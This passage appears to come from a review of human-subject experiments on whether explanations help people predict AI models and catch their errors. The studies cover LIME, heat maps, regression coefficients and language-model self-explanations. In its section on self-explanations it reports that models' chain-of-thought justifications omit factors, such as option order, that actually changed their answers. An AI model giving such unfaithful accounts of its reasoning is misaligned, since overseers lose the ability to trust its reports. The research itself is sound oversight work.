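| Prototype | Similar example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Composite | All four | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With LIME on tabular data, people made nearly 40 percent fewer errors than they did without explanations, a large effect if it is real. But even if no explanation had any effect, 20 comparisons would produce one significant result by chance, on average.

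The other results are too imprecise to show that the explanations failed. Anchors, for example, could have had any effect on accuracy for tabular data from a 4-point drop to a 14-point gain. It is also uncertain whether LIME works better for tables than for text, because the 10-point difference between its scores has a margin of error of about 13 points.

Practice may also account for some of the gains, because participants always worked without explanations first and with them second, as Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They also object that showing participants the true labels serves no purpose and could bias them.

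One of Hase and Bansal's test items shows that a rule doesn't help people predict the output when its condition isn't met. The classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The edited version began "A teary film", so the rule no longer applied. Participants needed to know what else could have kept the output positive, or what would make it negative. After reading explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 got this item right. In the Anchors study, they could have answered "I don't know" without penalty.

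Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. Composite and LIME explanations got the highest ratings, although composite explanations raised accuracy on tabular data by only 0.3 points. The ratings did not predict accuracy in the counterfactual test, but a weak relationship is possible. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

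### How much people learn from examples alone

Some studies find no benefit from explanations because people can learn a lot about a model just by watching it. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this with a visual question answering (VQA) model, which answers questions about photographs. Each of 280 online workers saw one question, such as "What time is it?", paired with 100 photographs. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. They trained on the first 50 photographs and were tested on the rest.

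Without feedback, workers predicted the model's exact answer 21 percent of the time. Workers who saw the model's real answer after each training photograph reached 51 percent in the test. Feedback also improved their accuracy at predicting whether the model would be right, by 13 percentage points from 63 percent. Workers learned, for example, that the model answered "daytime" instead of giving a clock time, and that it was bad at counting people.

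The researchers then added one of three explanations: bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers without naming them, a map of the image regions and words it attended to, or a Grad-CAM heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. None reliably changed how well workers did on either task, whether they saw the explanations throughout, only in training, or only in the test without any earlier feedback.

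The heat maps did seem to contain relevant information. A small neural network that received the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent when it received ordinary image features instead of the map. People may have been unable to extract this information by eye. The researchers noted that when they tried the tasks themselves, they easily saw nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

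An overseer who has time to review a hundred of a model's outputs may therefore do better to predict each output and then check the prediction than to read explanations. This approach is less promising for rare inputs, since a hundred ordinary cases may not include any.

### Local and global explanations

LIME and Anchors are local methods, so each explanation concerns one output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of explanation using hotel reviews, some genuine and some fake. People can identify the fakes only about 60 percent of the time, so participants had little prior knowledge to help them predict the models' outputs. The main model they had to predict was a version of BERT, an early language model, that had been trained to tell the reviews apart and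 did so with 90 percent accuracy.

Participants first guessed the model's output for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident in that output, without changing what the review said about the hotel. They could watch the confidence change as they typed. After every two reviews with explanations, they did one without, which reduced the memory burden that Hase and Bansal's participants had complained about.

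The local explanations highlighted words according to LIME or integrated gradients, another feature-attribution method. To make a global explanation, the researchers trained a linear model to copy BERT's outputs on 13,700 other reviews, and it matched BERT on 88 percent of them. They listed the 20 words that the linear model most strongly associated with each class, and also highlighted words in each review according to its weights.

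| Explanation during training | Outputs flipped in the test | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 57.1% |
| LIME | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.6% | 56.6% |
| Highlights from the linear copy | 21.3% | 60.5% |
| The same highlights plus the word lists | 31.6% | 55.7% |

Only people who had seen the word lists flipped reliably more outputs than the group without explanations. This is surprising because the lists described a simple imitation of BERT, while LIME and integrated gradients explained BERT itself. However, the lists also stayed the same from one review to the next, which gave participants more chances to memorize them, so the experiment doesn't purely compare local with global explanations.

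The lists did not help people predict BERT's outputs. Someone who knows a few words that push BERT towards "fake" can add or remove them, but to predict the output for an unedited review, they must weigh all its words against each other. An overseer with such a list could probably find inputs that fool the model, but might still be bad at predicting its outputs on ordinary inputs.

People can also learn something general from a local explanation if the features it mentions recur, as the snow behind the wolves did. Every census record in Hase and Bansal's experiment had the same fields, so a LIME weight for marital status in one record was a clue to how the model would treat the next. Film reviews share few important words, so a word like "bittersweet" may not appear again. This could explain why LIME's only reliable gain was on tabular data, although the results are too noisy to confirm it.

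### Whether the explanation stays on the screen

Arora and colleagues found that during training, participants who saw highlights from integrated gradients flipped 24 percent of BERT's outputs, compared with 15 percent for those who saw none. The advantage disappeared on reviews without highlights, so participants had used the explanations without learning much about the model from them.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue that hiding explanations during the test makes the task too hard to learn, so people fall back on what they already believe. They therefore kept the explanations, which were highlighted words, visible during the test. Their target models found the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and one followed the absurd rule of returning the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared.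 Without explanations, people predicted this model's answer only 16 percent of the time and chose the true answer 48 percent of the time. With the ten most influential words highlighted, they predicted the model's answer 58 or 69 percent of the time, depending on the attribution method. For an accurate model, highlights raised the share of correct predictions from 45 percent to 79 or 84 percent.

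These gains are much larger than any in Hase and Bansal's experiment, but they are hard to interpret. The model's answer was a piece of the passage, and the highlights marked the words that most influenced where that piece started and ended. Participants could often have found the answer by looking at the highlights, without working out the rule.

Explanations that don't reveal the model's output seem to help less. Chandrasekaran and colleagues kept their explanations on the screen and found no reliable gain. Hase and Bansal's prototype explanations helped in the counterfactual test, where people could see the explanation next to the question, but not in the forward test, where they had to remember it.

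An overseer often won't have an explanation of the case they need to predict, because methods such as LIME have to run the model on an input before they can explain its output, and by then the output is already known. Tests that hide the explanation more closely match the situation of someone who must predict what a model will do before it acts. Counterfactual tests can fairly leave the explanation visible, because it concerns the original input and not the edited one.

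### Where to look and what to look for

Heat maps have substantially improved people's predictions of some image classifiers. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and compared six attribution methods on three pairs of classes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs and heat maps, then predicted its output on seven new photographs without heat maps. They could look back at the examples they had studied. Each person saw only one type of explanation or none, so no type could benefit from practice with another.

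The first classifier confused huskies with wolves because it relied on the background, as in the earlier LIME test. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM heat maps predicted 84 percent of its outputs, compared with 63 percent for people without explanations. The second classifier separated two families of leaves. Three methods, not including Grad-CAM, were reliably better than no explanation, but the gains were smaller than for the first classifier. The third classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the methods helped people predict its outputs.

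Colin and colleagues tested whether heat maps failed on foxes because they were unfaithful. They used a common measure of faithfulness, which removes the most highlighted pixels and records how far the classifier's score falls. Heat maps that did better on this measure were no more useful, and possibly less useful. Colin and colleagues suggest instead that a heat map shows which part of an image the classifier relies on, but not which feature of that part matters. For huskies and wolves, the highlighted region contains snow or grass, which are easy to tell apart. But a highlighted ear on a fox could matter for its shape, size or color. Consistent with this explanation, heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The explanation is plausible but rests on only three pairs of classes.

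Explanations may not help even people with machine learning experience predict what a classifier will do. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked 43 people with such experience to predict whether a classifier that detects trains and buses would change its output after part of a photograph was blurred. People without explanations were right 57 percent of the time. With heat maps from Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, accuracy ranged from 58 to 65 percent. The researchers also drew artificial heat maps, using simple rules meant to point to the right answer. With these, people were right 68 percent of the time when the maps stayed on the screen and 54 percent when they saw the maps only during their own training. None of the differences was reliable, which is unsurprising with about six people per group.

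The participants' written responses are perhaps more informative. If the classifier had found no train or bus in the original photograph, blurring part of it did not change the output. Five of the six people without explanations mentioned this pattern, but only 3 of the 24 who saw Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad heat maps did. One person who saw heat maps instead wrote about vehicles at an angle of more than 45 degrees. The heat maps may have drawn attention to details of individual photographs and away from this simple pattern.

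Later work has separated the quality of an explanation from people's ability to use it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented a classifier that labeled a wavy line by whether one short stretch of it contained a peak or a valley, so they knew the true explanation of every output. Each explanation highlighted part of the line, and the researchers moved the highlight so that 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of it was in the right place. The 200 participants saw the highlights throughout, and their average accuracy was 69, 63, 54 and 53 percent respectively, where guessing would give 50. So faithfulness does matter, at least when the errors are large. Colin and colleagues may have missed this because their measure of faithfulness was imperfect, or because the methods they compared also differed in other ways.

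Even with perfect highlights showing them where to look, participants in Baer and colleagues' study had to work out the pattern themselves. Many stayed near chance while others did very well, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so an overseer couldn't rely on a sense of understanding to notice that an explanation was wrong.

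Unlike these classifiers, a language model can describe its own reasons, including the criteria it applied and the parts of the input it relied on, although its description may be false. Hong and Roth applied Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design to such self-explanations, with both people and language models as predictors.

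## Experiments on unfamiliar inputs and on catching the model's errors

An overseer often sees a model's output before anyone acts on it and has to judge whether it is right. This takes different knowledge from predicting the output. Someone who knows how the pneumonia model treats asthma can predict that it will give a patient with asthma a low risk score, but recognizing that the score is wrong requires knowing how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma. A doctor who knows nothing about the model could spot the error after seeing the score.

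People can catch errors without being able to predict them. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments. The person caught 12 percent of the agents' recorded errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third, often by looking at plots of the results and using scientific judgment. The agents relied more on code and logs to find errors.

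An overseer needs both kinds of knowledge to anticipate an error, for example when deciding whether to let a model handle a new group of patients. Experiments with apartment prices found that an explanation that helps people predict a model's behavior can also make its errors harder to catch.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both skills in the same people. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression model, mostly for New York's Upper West Side. One version of the model used two features:

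price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version kept these terms and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients, while others saw a black box that showed only the apartment's features and the resulting price. The coefficients are a complete mechanistic explanation of the model, like the formula for the drink-driving app. Both versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so the groups differed almost only in how the researchers presented the model.

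In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. One group did this without a model. The others saw the model's price for each of the first ten apartments. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's price, saw what it was, and then gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for. The guess tests forward simulation, and the estimate shows whether people would correct the model.

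On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients predicted its prices best. The reported statistics imply that their average error was about 0.6 standard deviations lower than that of people who saw the same model as a black box. People who saw the eight-feature model's coefficients did worst of the four groups, with an average error about 0.2 standard deviations higher than that of people who saw that model as a black box. Both sets of coefficients were complete and accurate, but people could apparently use only the shorter one. A second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices a tenth as high, gave similar results.

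The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom however few bedrooms there are, so it overprices such apartments. One had a single bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million, and it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives

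3 × 350,000 + 726 × 1,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000

People who had any version of the model gave higher estimates for these two apartments than people without one. For the invented apartment, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates about $37,000 closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw a black box. In the second experiment, the difference was about $7,000, which is nearly twice as large in proportion to the price. For the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the coefficients made no reliable difference to how closely people followed the model, but people who saw them estimated the sale price less accurately.

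Seeing the coefficients did not help people with the ordinary apartments either. People would have done better on average by accepting the model's prices for these apartments, but those who saw the two-feature formula followed the prices no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box. In the first experiment, however, those who saw the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

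### Why the formula got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who saw the coefficients corrected fewer errors. One is information overload, since people busy with the coefficients may not notice that an apartment is odd. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. People with the black box apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, and anchoring on that guess moved their own estimate in the right direction. People who saw the coefficients correctly expected the model to give a high price, and anchoring on this more accurate guess may have made them worse at correcting the model.

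The same observation is one of the few pieces of evidence on how well people predict a model's output for odd inputs. It suggests a mechanistic explanation helped them, as the theories of invariance imply it should. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention it while explaining their other results and did not set out to test it.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's price:

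weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first estimated $700,000, saw a model's price of $1.5 million and settled on $1.1 million would score 0.5. The average score was about the same for the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the odd prices.

In the fourth experiment, 800 participants were not asked to guess the model's price, so nobody could anchor on that guess. The experiment also added an even stranger apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For the odd apartments, half the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's price, by about a third of a standard deviation. With the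 message, the difference vanished for one apartment and was no longer reliable for the other.

Anchoring on one's own guess can't explain this result, but information overload can, though the researchers did not measure what participants had noticed. Alternatively, seeing the calculation may have made the high price look justified until the message gave people a reason to doubt it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend that designers consider flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them. They do not reject transparency, and had themselves used the coefficients to work out which apartments the model would misprice. An overseer with time to study a formula in advance might do the same, but someone pricing one apartment after another may never think to.

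### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on groups of inputs that were missing from a model's training data. They trained simple linear classifiers for three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and what profession a person had, based on a short online biography. The training data excluded defendants under 25 or 26, depending on the task, and biographies shorter than 281 characters. Each participant judged ten cases like those in the training data and ten out-of-distribution cases from the excluded groups.

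Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups. Some groups saw static explanations, in which colors marked the features or words that counted for or against an output. Others could also change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the AI's prediction responded, in effect making their own counterfactual explanations. Some groups had this help only during training, and a control group had no AI.

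People were not reliably more accurate with interactive explanations than with static ones, on familiar or unfamiliar cases, and interaction did not reduce how often they agreed with wrong predictions. But in both tasks about defendants, people were more likely to say the AI's help was useful when the explanations were interactive. Interaction may also have misdirected them. In the pretrial task, people who had interactive explanations more often named age and type of offence among the features that most influenced their decisions, and less often named prior convictions, which were more closely related to what defendants actually did.

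The AI lost more accuracy on unfamiliar cases than people did. In the pretrial task, the AI's accuracy fell from 68 to 55 percent, while the accuracy of people without AI fell from 61 to 56 percent. In all three tasks, people with AI help were less accurate than the AI alone on familiar cases. On unfamiliar cases, their accuracy was closer to the AI's but never reliably higher.

In the pretrial task, people agreed with the AI about 10 points less often on younger defendants, and they accepted fewer of its errors. At least part of this change must have come from people's own views of young defendants rather than any judgment about the AI, because agreement also fell in the groups that did not see the AI's predictions for the test cases.

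For biographies, agreement was slightly higher on the unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short texts left people unsure of their own answers, so they turned to the AI. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied reliance under covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the correct answers does not. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), that study found that people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution inputs, where it performed worse. So people don't necessarily become more cautious on unfamiliar inputs. Much may depend on whether an unfamiliar case makes them doubt the model or their own judgment.

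Warning people about the shift may be safer than hoping they notice it. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, turned a measure of whether an input was out-of-distribution into a "confidence score" for medical applications. The score helped participants trust high-scoring results and disregard low-scoring ones. The score doesn't explain any output, but it serves a similar purpose to the red message about bathrooms.

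No experiment seems to have varied both the kind of explanation and how unfamiliar the inputs are while asking people to predict a model's outputs. Liu and colleagues came closest. They compared static attributions with counterfactuals that participants made themselves, on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, but they asked participants what the defendant would do, not what the AI would predict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to predict the model's outputs, but compared one kind of explanation with none. On familiar inputs, the kinds of explanation differ by only a few points. The philosophical theories imply that mechanistic explanations help more than rules and because-statements on unfamiliar inputs, but this has not been tested in people.

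### Cues that nobody mentioned

A model may also fail on new inputs because it relies on a cue that the overseer has no reason to suspect. The snow behind the wolves was a fairly easy cue to find, since nearly half the students suspected it before they saw any explanations. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when people don't know which cue to look for.

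In one case, they trained a model to estimate age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital's tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. They counted a model as reliant on the tag if adding the tag to other images switched the output to "pre-puberty" more than 85 percent of the time. They also made models that relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

Heat maps usually highlighted the tag in images that contained one. But they also tended to highlight it when the model did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a problem. With only untagged images, an engineer would have to notice that the maps looked subtly different from those of a sound model, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps did not reliably reveal the problem this way. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed when a model relied on the blurred background, even in images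 that contained it.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Only some participants knew that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue. One group saw heat maps made with SmoothGrad. A second saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, affects an output. A third saw the training images that most influenced an output, and a control group saw only the outputs. The table gives the median ratings.

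| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasize that only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. It is unsurprising that TCAV worked best with a warning, since somebody has to think of a concept before TCAV can test it. The ratings are a little more encouraging than the paper's title. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or TCAV rated the flawed model 3 and the sound one 4, while people without explanations rated both 4. These explanations may have raised some doubts about the flawed model, but not enough for people to reject it.

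*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment of whether some explanation methods can reveal unknown cues, but it evaluates the methods with a computed score. A good score doesn't guarantee that people could find the cue. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, for example, a small neural network got useful information from heat maps that did not help people.

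### Guessing what a language model can do

People who use language models often have no explanation of the model's behavior and must judge from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants rated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their rating. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

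For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change seemed likely. They could partly predict from the text of the questions when people would change their expectations, so people evidently extrapolate in consistent ways. For example, people may expect a model that can answer college physics questions to be able to do elementary mathematics, as they would expect of a person.

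Language models don't always have the same pattern of abilities as people, so a more capable model can get more questions wrong in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user sees that the first model is limited and gives it 100 questions, all arithmetic, which it answers correctly. The user thinks the second model is good at mathematics in general and gives it 100 questions of each of the three types. The second model gets 200 of the 300 right, or 67 percent, although it can answer everything the first model can.

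Something similar happened with real models. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when mistakes did little harm. But when mistakes did serious harm, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones, because a few answers had made people too confident in them. GPT-4 was among the most capable models in the study, and current models will fail on different questions, but how people generalize from a few answers may change more slowly.

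Vafa and colleagues studied only predictions of whether a model would be right, which is easier to predict than its exact answer. Still, an overseer needs to predict this when deciding which tasks to give a model.

### Accepting advice, right or wrong

Many studies have found that people make better decisions with an AI's help when the AI explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their results. In the apartment task, for example, people's average error was about $331,000 on their own and $232,000 with the model, but the model's own error was $200,000.

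Bansal and colleagues instead chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Among those with AI help, one group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while other groups also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions.

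People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations gave no reliable benefit beyond the confidence figure. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) similarly found that details of a system's training data, design or performance led people to follow both its correct and incorrect recommendations more often.

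The balance between these effects depends on how often the AI is right, so it can change under distribution shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people without explanations accept 80 percent of an AI's correct answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, and that explanations raise these figures to 85 and 70 percent. In a task with two possible answers, people are right when they accept a correct answer or reject a wrong one. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, their accuracy is

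without explanations: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74

with explanations: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.74

The explanations seem harmless. But if the AI's accuracy falls to 60 percent on new inputs and people's habits stay the same, then

without explanations: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68

with explanations: 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.63

An experiment on familiar cases would not detect this cost.

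One remedy for over-reliance is to explain the alternative answer as well. In a pilot study with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues showed some people highlights of words that supported the AI's answer, and showed others highlights for both possible answers. Highlights for both answers reduced over-reliance, presumably because they prompted people to consider the alternative. Someone who saw only the highlighted praise at the start of a review, for example, might stop reading before its negative ending. But people who saw highlights for both answers performed worse overall than people who saw highlights for one. In the main study, explaining both answers only when the AI was unsure did not reliably improve people's accuracy either.

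### Contrasts with what people expect

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tests explanations that address a person's likely mistake by contrasting the AI's reasoning with a likely human response to the same task. Compared with explanations that justify only the AI's answer, these improved people's own decision-making skills without making their decisions with the AI less accurate.

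Better skills should help people catch the model's errors, because someone who knows the right answer can recognize a wrong one. Better skills would not necessarily help people predict the model. To help with prediction, an explanation could contrast the model's output with what people expect it to do. People who saw the apartment model as a black box seem to have expected it to allow for odd layouts, so a useful contrast might be "you may expect a lower price because there is only one bedroom, but the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless". The apartment experiments suggest that such a contrast would improve people's predictions, but that people might still need a separate reminder to question the price.

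Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four kinds of explanation in the same task. They asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications, divided about equally among six groups. One group had no AI, and another saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83 percent. The other four groups also saw one of these:

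- the three most similar past applications, with the AI's prediction for each
- a feature attribution
- a rule in the form of an anchor, with its precision and coverage
- three counterfactuals

After eight practice applications with feedback, everyone judged eight more without it. The AI was wrong about three of these.

Cau and Spano found that none of the explanations they tested significantly improved the accuracy of people's decisions, although they had expected attributions to produce the most accurate ones. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they had set the significance threshold in advance at a p-value below 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest, with a p-value of 0.0149, followed by attributions with 0.0349. Similar cases and rules had no detectable effect. The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect on people. When it was high, the odds that they agreed with the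 AI more than tripled.

A later, exploratory analysis separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. On the usual reading of its coefficients, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong, enough to raise accuracy from 40 to 61 percent, and made almost no difference when it was right. If so, people rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice, which is the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found. Cau and Spano interpret the analysis more cautiously and suggest that counterfactuals sometimes confused people when the AI was right.

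The result needs replication because it rests on three wrong predictions and about 48 people who saw counterfactuals. None of the cases was designed to be out-of-distribution. Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the attributions, so an overseer who picked the clearest explanation would not have chosen the kind that may have helped most with the AI's errors.

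## Experiments in which people predict a language model from its own explanations

A language model can explain its own answers fluently and in almost any form. Suppose a model says that a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, is hard to find in Casablanca. It might explain this answer with a cause (Moroccans rarely eat pork), a contrast (a BLT would be easy to find in Chicago), or a rule (any dish with pork is hard to find in a Muslim-majority country).

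These self-explanations are either chain-of-thought, where the model reasons step by step in writing before it answers, or post-hoc, where it justifies an answer it has already given. One might expect chain-of-thought explanations to be more faithful, because the model writes the reasoning before it answers.

Neither kind of explanation has to match the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing the order of the options in multiple-choice questions lowered models' accuracy by up to 36 percent. The models' explanations never mentioned the order and justified whichever answer the model had chosen. An overseer who read them would have had no reason to expect that reordering the options would change the answer.

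### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that later studies of self-explanations have built on. In the paper's example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has led the reader to a wrong prediction, even though the model is right about penguins.

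For each explanation, a language model wrote several follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues then calculated two scores, using only the follow-ups to which the explanation implies an answer:

precision = share of these follow-ups on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these follow-ups

Suppose the follow-up questions to the explanation "all birds can fly" are "Can penguins fly?", "Can sparrows fly?", "Can a robin cross a canyon?" and "Can bats fly?" The explanation implies nothing about bats, so that question doesn't count. The reader predicts "yes" for the other three. If the model says "yes" about sparrows and robins but "no" about penguins, precision is 2/3.

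One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring words like "can" and "a". The penguin and sparrow questions share one word out of three, and neither shares any with the canyon question. The average similarity is (1/3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.11, so generality is 0.89. An explanation with low generality lets the reader predict the model's answers only to near-copies of the original question.

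Chen and colleagues asked readers to judge what answer followed from the explanation, using common sense to fill any gaps, rather than guess freely. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, but "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks. Some cases were unclear. After one model had compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, readers disagreed about whether they could predict its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because they knew it would compare lifespans but not what lifespans it would use.

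The target models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts. Given a post and two replies, they also chose which reply people would prefer. People predicted the models' answers on StrategyQA, and GPT-4 predicted their choices on the preference task.

| Target model | Explanation | Precision on StrategyQA | Precision on preferences |
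|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Chain-of-thought | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Post-hoc | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | Chain-of-thought | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | Post-hoc | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Chain-of-thought explanations had no clear advantage. People were more consistent with their own explanations than GPT-4 was with its own. When Chen and colleagues asked people to explain their answers to StrategyQA questions and then answer follow-ups, their explanations had a precision of 91.5 percent, compared with 82.8 percent for GPT-4 on the same questions. On the BLT question, for example, GPT-4 explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork, then answered that pork belly is not hard to find in Casablanca.

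Nobody made predictions without the explanations, so these scores are not simulatability gains. The models answered about 76 percent of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so a well-informed person who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer to each follow-up might have come close to the average precision of 80 percent. Precision also excludes the questions where an explanation doesn't help, about 40 percent of the StrategyQA follow-ups. An overseer would still have to predict the model's answers to those.

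Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. Across different explanations of the same question, plausibility and precision correlated at only 0.01. Noisy ratings can't account for this, since two people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39. Picking the most convincing explanation would therefore not have helped an overseer predict the model better. Chen and colleagues add that training a model to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more useful for prediction.

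### A small gain in accuracy and a large one in confidence

Hong and Roth added the missing baseline by having people predict GPT-4's answers both without and with its explanations. Their 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models frequently. The study used 50 StrategyQA questions with seven follow-ups each. In the first phase, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up, and predicted whether GPT-4 would answer the follow-up "yes" or "no". In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The instructions stressed predicting the model's answer even if participants thought it would be wrong.

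Accuracy was 0.614 without explanations and 0.634 with them, so the normalized gain was

(0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614) = 0.05

The explanations removed about 5 percent of people's errors, which amounts to roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale, which is 65 percent of the distance to the top. Accuracy and confidence aren't strictly comparable, but confidence clearly rose much more. People may have overestimated how well they understood the model, as they do with how zippers work, and the fluent explanations may have contributed to this.

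Even the small gain in accuracy is uncertain. Its margin of error would be about 5 points if all the predictions were independent, so the true effect could be zero. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the phase without explanations always came first, so practice could have raised accuracy and confidence. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations consistently improve prediction for people as well as language models, but their human data don't support so strong a claim.

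The next table shows people's accuracy on each type of follow-up, with 100 predictions per type in each phase. Language models wrote the first three types freely. The others are specific kinds of edit.

| Follow-up | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | +0.01 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
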